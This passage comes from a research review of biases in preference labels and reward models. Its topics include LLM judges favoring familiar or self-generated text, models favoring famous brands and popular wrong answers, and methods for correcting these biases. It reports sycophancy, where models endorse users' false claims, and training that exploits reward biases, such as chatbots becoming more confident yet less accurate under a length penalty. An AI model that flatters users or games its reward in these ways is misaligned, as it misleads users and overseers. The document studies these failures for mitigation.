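LLM judges supply many of the labels that developers use, so their biases matter too. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) identifies "familiar knowledge bias" as one of six faults in judges. Given a question about a common idiom, for example, a judge might choose the answer that repeats familiar text over the one that does what the user asked. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models overvalue frequent words.

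Predictability may also explain why judges favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words of answers from their own model family as to those of other answers. Adjusting for this predictability removed 61% of their apparent preference for their own family. It remains unclear whether predictability causes the preference or accompanies other features they favor.

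Preference training that teaches a model to write predictably might also teach it to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having every version of each model judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. They held length fixed and asked which story was better. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, though the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

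Training changed the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more *creative*, one Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words in scrambled order to the original 87% of the time. All the judges could do the task when asked which story was better, so the main result does not depend on that failure. In the main test, however, each pair compared stories from different training stages, and the later stories were generally more predictable. The test therefore cannot show whether a judge was responding to predictability or to later models' writing in general.

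This result does not contradict the findings from HelpSteer, where the labels came from people. It makes it less likely that small models increasingly favor predictable text because of their own training.

### Famous wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

A preference for famous names is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, wrote several versions of each multiple-choice question, changing only the wrong options. These varied in fame, which the researchers measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. In one example, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

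The paper's headline result is that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time when every wrong option was more famous than the correct one. That figure comes from one model on one dataset, and it is the share of choices that went to the more popular half of the options, which would be 50% by chance. The paper also reports a strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong, but the design makes this almost unavoidable, because when the correct answer is the least famous of the four, every mistake is a choice of something more famous.

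Accuracy is a better test, because it should fall when the wrong options become more famous. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one dataset.

| Model | Random wrong options | All more famous than the answer | All less famous than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
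| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Fame did not lower the accuracy of the four smaller models, and Gemma's rose. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with little connection to the question is easy to rule out. But the same four models lost 3 to 6 points when one wrong option was very famous and two were moderately famous. The two stronger models lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong options were more famous. Famous names seem to mislead models on some questions, but far less than one would expect from the 66% figure.

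### A known brand against invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had made-up ones. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

A model that only slightly prefers one brand name may choose it every time when two products are otherwise identical, so a unanimous choice does not imply a strong preference. To measure the strength of the preference, Chu and Hou gave an invented brand better specifications and checked when the models switched to it. The models chose the invented brand half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price about 7% lower. They chose it about 97% of the time when its specifications were clearly better. Ratings,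 prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings across all the experiments on specifications, while the brand explained 1.2%.

Results varied by model. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. All three also responded to claims they could not check. When an invented brand's description cited a fabricated clinical trial or similar authority, its win rate rose from about 4% to 73%, with identical specifications.

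Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, used real web pages and varied how famous the brand was. For each of 24 shopping questions, four models ranked the same five product pages. The researchers changed only the brand and product names on one page. Its average rank worsened from 3.21 with the real names to 3.65 with invented ones.

Most of that loss came from the brand name, but the brand's level of fame made little difference. When the page carried another real brand's name and an invented product name, a better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above a less-known one, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the less-known brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one. The models' rankings apparently depended on whether they recognized a brand, much as the recognition heuristic would predict, but not on how famous it was.

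Fame mattered more when the models had to name brands themselves. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions in Italian. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per 100. Letting the models search the web did not reduce this advantage. Famous brands may also be better or easier to buy, so this part of the study does not show that fame alone caused the mentions. Still, fame may affect which brands a model mentions without determining which one it ranks first on a given list.

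### Models name Nike but recommend Brooks

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for fame. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories. In a separate conversation for each category, the models recommended brands and then picked one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand that models named most often.

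The brands that models named were mostly market leaders, while many of the brands they picked had a smaller or more specialized following. The shifts included Nike to Brooks for running shoes, Chrome to Firefox, WhatsApp to Signal, and Google to DuckDuckGo. There were exceptions, such as Dell to Apple for laptops. When a model's recommendations included the brand it had named, it still picked that brand 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected from a random choice.

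These results are compatible with the experiments on invented brands. Brooks and Firefox are less dominant than Nike and Chrome, but all four appear in any large language model's training data. Models may favor familiar names over unfamiliar ones, while other factors determine which familiar name they choose.

To see when these preferences form, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. At every stage, the model chose from a list containing the brand that the 102 models usually named, the one they usually picked, and a third brand. Parikh measured how probable the usual pick was compared with the usual name, averaged over the 26 categories. The usual pick's share rose only slightly or fell when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training with DPO then raised it by 11 points in Tulu 3 8B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B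 and 24 in OLMo 3 7B. The last result is less certain, because the brands that OLMo 3 7B picked when it generated answers did not change until the next stage, reinforcement learning.

The preference data contained almost no examples of this choice. Parikh looked at requests for advice in the 26 categories among 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo models. The usual pick was named first in three preferred answers and one rejected answer, and the market leader was named first in five of each. The models could hardly have learned to recommend Brooks from direct comparisons with Nike.

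They must have generalized from something else in the data, though nobody knows what. A developer who searched the labels for brand names would therefore have found almost nothing, even though training on them changed which brands the model favored. Other everyday choices changed in a similar way. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after imitation training and 67% after DPO.

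These changes are also not evidence of what human raters like. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3. For the OLMo models, LLM judges supplied half of the labels, and the other half came from assuming that a large model's answer is better than a much smaller model's. Parikh suspects that the judges' preferences explain the shift. In support of this, Tulu's preferences moved 8 points toward GPT-4o's favorite brand in categories where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model disagreed, though Parikh tested a newer GPT-4o than the one that labeled the data. A similar test found no clear movement of the OLMo models toward the large model's favorites.

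The shift toward lesser-known brands is compatible with typicality bias, because the most probable brand after "I recommend" may differ from the most probable one after "name a browser". Tulu's base model already continued a sentence of advice with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Preference training may have strengthened associations with brands that were typical in advice, even though they were not the most famous.

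### What hiding the model's name prevents

Arenas have good reason to hide models' names until after the vote, since labels about who wrote a text affect people's judgments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated arguments 3.90 on average when they were labeled as human-written and 3.14 when they were labeled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style chose AI-written passages more often when the passages were labeled as human work. These experiments compared human and AI labels, so they do not measure the effect of a famous company's name.

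Model names can also influence LLM judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score texts with true and false labels, and the scores changed with the label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this kind of test cannot separate the effect of a model's reputation from a judge's preference for itself. If Claude scores a text higher when the label says Claude wrote it, either could be the reason.

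Hiding models' names removes only the influence of the names themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. With the names hidden, their preference for their own answers raised those answers by an average of 1.24 places, and showing the names reduced this effect by only 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to style or ways of reasoning, which remain visible when names are hidden. Regular visitors to an arena might also learn to recognize a model's style, though none of these studies tested that. Any famous names within an answer also remain visible.

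### Do people prefer answers that mention famous names?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would show people two answers that differ only in whether they mention a famous name or an obscure one, and ask which they prefer. It would have to include pairs in which the named products are about equally good, because preferring a better product is not popularity bias.

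The closest evidence from real votes concerns news sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 1,534 votes from Search Arena in which both answers cited at least one news outlet. After controlling for length and number of citations, neither the outlets' quality ratings nor their political leaning predicted which answer won. If voters had paid close attention to the outlets, quality would probably have mattered. But Yang did not measure fame, and a well-known outlet can have a low quality rating. Answers citing Wikipedia had a slight disadvantage in the same arena, which also doesn't suggest that voters reward famous sources, though Wikipedia is only one source.

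The claim that preference labels favor famous names rests on analogy. Mere exposure and the recognition heuristic describe human judgment in other settings. Betting markets are an uncertain comparison, since famous clubs were sometimes better value than obscure ones, and bettors leaned toward favorites even when researchers hid the teams' names. The brand experiments measured what models choose, and models can learn to favor a name from pretraining or from an LLM judge rather than from human labels. Human labels do correlate with typical wording, but there is not yet evidence of a similar correlation with fame.

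## Detecting and correcting a shared bias

A developer who suspects that raters share a bias can change how the raters label, correct the reward learned from their labels, or do both. Starting with the labeling makes sense because any bias kept out of the data doesn't have to be corrected later.

### Changing how raters give labels

When researchers asked football fans to estimate the margin of a game instead of picking a side, the fans stopped leaning toward favorites. A developer could likewise ask raters how many factual errors each answer contains and work out the preference from their estimates. This should help if raters normally skip the hard question and answer an easier one. It can't help with errors that raters fail to notice. Crowdworkers missed many errors even when Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy separately and when Hosking and colleagues asked them to mark errors instead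 of rating overall quality.

Separate ratings can reveal a bias even when they don't prevent it. Nvidia's raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to measure the raters' preference for typical wording. The "surprisingly popular" rule also collects extra information by having raters predict one another's choices as well as make their own, but its main tests used questions with known answers.

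Who gives the label may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because it feels more supportive, even to a rater who knows better, or because the rater shares the user's belief. Raters are most likely to share the belief when they wrote the prompt, because the mistake is then their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that chatbots trained on labels from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than chatbots trained on other people's labels.

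The people who write Arena prompts also vote on the responses, so the conjecture matters for any developer who trains on those votes. Shapira and colleagues did not test it. A simple test would have each prompt's writer and a stranger label the same pairs of responses, then compare how often each prefers the response that agrees with a false claim. Strangers can lack context, though, since the person who asked for a birthday poem knows best whether it suits the friend. They can also share a common misconception, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

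### Auditing raters' working conditions

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress can give raters a shared bias. They suspect that people who label under sustained strain, or who read many distressing conversations, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. That answer's share of all labels then rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%, and a reward model would learn a gap of 0.12. At an optimization pressure of β = 10, the gap multiplies the answer's odds by 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce the 3 points. (These numbers are illustrative.)

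An audit would test whether raters favor validation more as a session goes on or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether raters at the same contractor change together when their workload or instructions change. If their choices stay stable once the auditor accounts for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. Developers usually check a reward model by comparing its choices with labels held back from training, but this check would miss the bias if the same raters supplied those labels.

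Outsiders rarely have such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit of finished chatbots. It uses 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety questions. Software measures features of each answer, such as how early validation appears and the ratio of validation to advice. If stressed raters shaped the reward, validation should be most prominent when users are in distress, rather than uniformly high.

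The audit has no results yet. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B. Because that model's preference ratings came partly from GPT-4o, the pilot can test whether the measurements work, but not whether stress changes human labels. Most of the evidence that data workers are under strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing chatbot answers.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

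If the labels are already biased, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of answers with the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement with users' false claims. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. For each prompt, the penalty on agreeing answers is

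$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If the correcting answers already have the higher average, the penalty is zero.

Suppose a user states the wrong year for a treaty, and the starting model agrees half the time. The reward is 0.2 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.2\beta}$, so the penalty for agreeing is 0.2, which makes the two rewards equal. After training with the penalty, the policy still agrees half the time. At β = 10, it would have agreed 88% of the time without the penalty.

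This blocks amplification but does not recover the result of training on unbiased labels. If the 0.2 lead is a 0.6 bonus for agreeing minus a 0.4 quality deficit, removing the whole bonus would have cut agreement to 2%. The formula can't do that because it uses only the rewards, which combine the bonus and the deficit.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Both versions require software that can detect when a user's claim is false and when an answer endorses it, because penalizing all agreement would also penalize the model for confirming true claims. An LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of a model's internal activations could detect agreement, but users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish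 from a mild endorsement.

Detection errors matter more as optimization pressure rises, because training shifts the policy toward the kind of agreement that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the agreement is indirect, and the other nine receive the penalty of 0.2. If half of all answers agree at the start, the missed answers grow from 5% of the output to 28% at β = 10. Overall agreement rises to 62% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20.

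Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Their result supports the general approach, but nobody has yet shown that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

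Instead of adjusting the final score, a developer can change what the reward model bases it on. The language model inside a reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a final layer converts them into a reward. The method in *One Bias After Another* removes the part of the activations that corresponds to a bias. For a bias against hedging, it works as follows:

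1. Write each answer in two versions, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12."
2. Average the activations for the hedged versions and for the direct ones. Subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction $p$, which the researchers call a probe.
3. For any new answer with activations $h$, compute $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, which has no component along that direction.
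4. Pass the result to the final layer to get the corrected reward.

The two versions have the same content, so the direction should reflect the hedge and not the quality of the answer. The developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model.

The researchers tested this on five open reward models. Before the correction, adding a hedge to correct answers made the models an average of 22.6% less accurate at choosing them over wrong ones. The correction reduced this loss in all five. Afterward, the models still scored the direct version of an answer above the hedged one when they could identify the right answer, but scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't.

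The results for length show that earlier efforts to remove a bias can reverse it. Removing the length direction from an old reward model that favored long answers cut the rank correlation between its rewards and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate test set. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced that bias too.

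The corrections for length, hedging and answer position had little effect on general accuracy. Together, they lowered the reward models' average score on the RewardBench 2 test from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the models chose the best of 64 answers to math problems.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A good reward model should prefer high confidence for questions it gets right and low confidence for those it gets wrong. The table shows the correlation between the model's preferred confidence and its correctness after they removed none, half or all of the confidence directions.

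| Reward model | None removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in the first model and cut it by more than half in the other two. A developer therefore has to tune the strength of the removal for each reward model, which requires some questions with known answers.

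The method worked less well on sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A single direction may be too simple to capture sycophancy, because agreement is a fault only if the user is wrong, whereas hedging and length can be seen in the answer alone.

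### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Developers often have many cheap labels from a language model and a small number of more trustworthy ones from people. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate how far off the model's labels are.

Suppose an LLM judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 65% of them. On 100 pairs that people also labeled, the judge picked the longer answer 64% of the time and people picked it 56% of the time. The judge seems to favor length 8 points more than people do, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 65 − 8 = 57%. With only 100 pairs, that 8-point gap could easily be wrong by several points.

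Earlier methods apply the full correction, which is right on average but noisy. Frankel and colleagues multiply it by a number $a$ between 0 and 1. If the cheap labels far outnumber the trusted ones, the best choice is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of trusted labels, and $S$ is the variance in the trusted labels that the judge's labels can't account for. If $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal, $a$ is one half, and the estimate in the example would be 61%. More trusted labels bring $a$ closer to 1. In actual training, the method applies this correction to gradients, which specify how each batch of labels should change the model, and it adjusts $a$ as training proceeds.

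Frankel and colleagues trained the final layer of a small reward model with human labels for 5% of the pairs. Other reward models, called teachers, labeled the rest. The teachers' labels differed from human labels mainly on matters of style, such as wordiness and formatting. The table gives accuracy at predicting human choices on new pairs.

| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels, no correction | Full correction | ABC-Align |
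|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained final layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align performed best with every teacher. In the last row, using the teacher's labels raised accuracy by 5 points even though that teacher agreed with people no more often than chance. The best result also came from the second-best teacher. Some of the gain may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information in the teacher's labels.

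In a separate experiment with DPO, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with human labels for 5% of the pairs, compared with 64% for training on those human labels alone. The researchers simulated the teacher by flipping 10% of the human labels at random. These random errors don't depend on what the answers look like, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared bias.

The method corrects a judge's biases only where they differ from those of the people who supply the trusted labels. If ordinary raters label the treaty question, 55% choose the polished wrong answer, and a perfect correction would make the judge's labels favor that answer at the same rate. To remove a bias that people share, a developer needs trusted labels from people who have checked the answers. A thousand labels from raters who looked up the facts could then be more useful than many thousands of quick votes.

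Frankel and colleagues tried something similar on grade-school math, where software can check the answers. They trained a small Llama model with checked rewards for some prompts and a teacher's less reliable rewards for the rest. The model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of prompts were checked and 75.2% when 30% were checked. The full correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

### Can arena votes correct a reward model?

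Arenas are another possible source of trusted human judgments. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) noticed that reward models gave some chatbots much higher scores than their Chatbot Arena ratings would predict. The clearest case was a small version of Google's Gemma that other researchers had tuned on preference data. Some reward models scored its answers above those of much stronger models.

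To correct this, Zhu and colleagues compare the overrated chatbot with a reference, GPT-4o-mini. They add a constant $\Delta$ to the rewards of all the overrated chatbot's answers, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\bigl(s_i^{O} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\bigr) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}.$$

Here $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the rewards for the overrated and reference chatbots' answers to prompt $i$, $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and $E_O$ and $E_R$ are their arena ratings. The left side is the overrated chatbot's win rate according to the rewards, and the right side is its expected win rate among arena voters. Zhu and colleagues used the adjusted rewards to relabel pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, then trained the reward model further on the new labels.

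Zhu and colleagues applied this to five reward models. The most biased one improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat section of RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones in different styles. Further training on labels without the adjustment barely helped. The least biased model got slightly worse overall. They also used the most improved reward model to train a Qwen chatbot, whose score on an instruction-following test rose from 72.1% to 74.5%. Training with the original reward model raised it only to 72.3%.

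The adjustment could also introduce Chatbot Arena's own biases. GPT-4o-mini, the reference, was among the models that fell when Li and colleagues adjusted the arena's ratings for style. If the ratings used for calibration still include that style advantage, the method penalizes the other chatbot too much and trains the reward model to favor GPT-4o-mini's style.

The adjustment reversed the labels' preference for emoji and bold text. Before it, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones; afterward, they appeared 0.6 times as often. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. The slight preference for length remained, with a ratio of 1.05 before and 1.06 after, and the ratio for exclamation marks also hardly changed.

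A single constant for each chatbot can't separate the good traits of its answers from the bad ones. If the overrated Gemma model uses more emoji and also gives clearer explanations, the adjustment penalizes both. The gains on RM-Bench suggest that the calibration removed more bias than it added for most of these reward models. A developer would have to compare calibration on raw ratings with calibration on style-adjusted ones to rule out that it transferred arena voters' taste to the reward models.

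### When a correction strengthens another bias

All these corrections change the reward, and training then looks for high reward under the new rules. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama chatbot with a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four chatbots at each setting. When $\lambda$ is 8, every extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 8 points.

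| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the chatbot answers in its own words. The last measure is the chance that the chatbot states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence is no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

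The penalty shortened answers by 17%, as the researchers intended, but the chatbots also became more confident while getting fewer answers right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the average length would have thought the correction had worked.

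A likely reason for the rise in confidence is that hedges make answers longer. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty lowers those scores further. This explains the large fall in accuracy less well, though some of that fall may come from the chatbot having less room to work out an answer. The experiment also used only one small chatbot and one reward model.

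Removing a bias can make the result worse if that bias was offsetting another. Suppose a long, careful answer gets 0.4 for being correct and an undeserved 0.4 for length, while a short wrong answer gets an undeserved 0.5 for sounding confident. The careful answer leads by 0.3. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 10, the trained policy gives the careful one 95% of the time. If the developer removes the length bonus, the wrong answer leads by 0.1, and the trained policy gives the careful answer only 27% of the time.

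Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 chatbot answers about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor them. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

### Classes of outcome

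*Reward Bias Substitution* evaluates a correction by comparing two chatbots, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and checking whether true quality changed and whether any bias other than the one being corrected changed.

| True quality | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
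| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty experiment falls into the bottom right cell, if accuracy on TriviaQA stands in for true quality. In a contaminated success, the benefit of removing the target bias outweighs the harm from the new one. A developer could easily miss the new bias because the chatbot is better overall.

The results of other corrections depend on the data used to measure the bias. A developer might estimate the reward for length from human labels or from an LLM judge's labels, and subtract a different amount in each case. If one version succeeds and the other overcorrects, nobody can call the method a success without saying which data it used.

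### Why scores on a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Researchers usually test reward models on a fixed set of prompts and answers. They may measure how often the model picks the better answer, or whether its rewards still correlate with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the test set lists the true quality of every answer.

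The proof keeps the test set, the rewards and the correction the same and changes only the starting model. The test scores don't depend on the starting model, so they stay identical. The trained policy can differ, because training reweights the starting model's own answers. The researchers construct four starting models for which the same correction leads to the four different outcomes.

The same length correction to a reward model can help one starting model and harm another, even though the reward model's score on a fixed test set is the same in both cases. For example, if a starting model writes correct answers but sometimes pads them, removing the reward for length makes its answers concise and easier to use. If it instead alternates between long, careful answers and short, confident mistakes, the correction makes the mistakes more common.

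Tests that check only the order of two answers also miss changes in the size of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards leaves every ranking the same, but it affects training as much as doubling β does. At β = 10, doubling the rewards would turn an 88–12 split into 98–2.

Published corrections have had this problem. The researchers retested a method by Huang and colleagues that adjusts rewards until they no longer correlate with length across a whole test set. On five reward models, it lowered the average strength of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation often grew stronger. After the correction, four of the five models favored shorter answers on general questions, and all five favored longer ones on math. With one model, math accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

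The probe method did better in the same retest. It improved the quality of the selected answers for four of the five reward models but lowered it for the fifth.

### What measuring the trained policy adds

A second theorem is that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring how true quality and each of the other biases change between the policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those changes determine which cell of the table applies. In practice, developers rarely know true quality and have to rely on substitutes, such as factual questions with known answers, which cover only part of what users want.

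The researchers recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. A report on the correction should include the overall size of the rewards and the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

A review of 30 published correction methods found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the results of the retests. Studies of another twelve measured the trained policy or selected answers and found an improvement, but did not track the other biases, so contaminated success was still possible. Studies of the remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's quality at all. No study of any of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of the methods may still have worked.

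Tracking more biases doesn't remove the problem entirely, because training can still exploit a feature that nobody measured. The researchers concede that a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". The measurements are also averages, which can hide changes. If a correction makes half the answers much more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, average confidence stays the same.

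### A test sequence for fame

Fame is a useful example because nobody has yet shown that raters favor answers with famous names. A developer who suspects that they do could proceed as follows.

1. **Look for a pattern in existing labels.** Measure the fame of names in each answer, for instance by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and add the difference to a style-control regression. This costs little, but a positive weight could also mean that famous products are better or that better answers cite well-known people.

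2. **Write counterfactual pairs.** Take an answer that recommends a product and change only the name, keeping the price, specifications and reviews the same. Include famous, obscure and invented names, because models may distinguish real brands from invented ones without preferring the most famous. Add factual questions on which the famous name is wrong, such as Einstein for the discovery of fission, and others on which it is right.

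3. **Check that the change affected only fame.** Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, provide a model for this step. They took pairs from Nvidia's human-labeled dataset and inserted one distracting feature at a time, such as a citation, confident wording or a claim that most people prefer an answer. A strong language model then filtered out cases in which the change had altered which answer was really better. They also counted only pairs that a judge had originally gotten right, so that lack of knowledge would not look like bias. Their 12 types of bias do not include fame, but the same procedure would work. Since the filtering model might itself favor famous names, people should check a sample.

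4. **Show the pairs to raters in random order.** If the true share of votes for the famous name is 55%, about 800 independent labels give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split. The developer should spread them over many pairs and raters, because repeated labels from the same person or on the same pair add less information. Some raters should look up the facts before choosing. If they stop favoring the famous name, the preference was probably a shortcut and not something they want on reflection.

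5. **Score the same pairs with the reward model.** If raters split 50–50 but the reward model favors fame, the bias arose in the reward model. Additional counterfactual examples or a probe could correct it. If raters favor fame too, the developer needs different instructions for them or trusted labels from people who checked the answers. The developer should build the correction with one set of names and test it on another, since it might otherwise work only for the brands it was built on.

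6. **Train with and without the correction.** Use at least two starting models and the same optimization pressure, then collect answers to new prompts. This step is necessary even if the labels contain almost no famous names, because training can still change which brands a model recommends, as it did in Parikh's study.

7. **Measure more than fame.** Count how often the answers contain famous names, and check accuracy separately on questions where the famous name is right and where it is wrong. If accuracy falls on questions where it is right, the correction has gone too far. Length, stated confidence, agreement with false claims and number of citations should also stay about the same. If famous names become rarer but citations double, the chatbot may have replaced one sign of authority with another, and the developer should repeat the test with citations.
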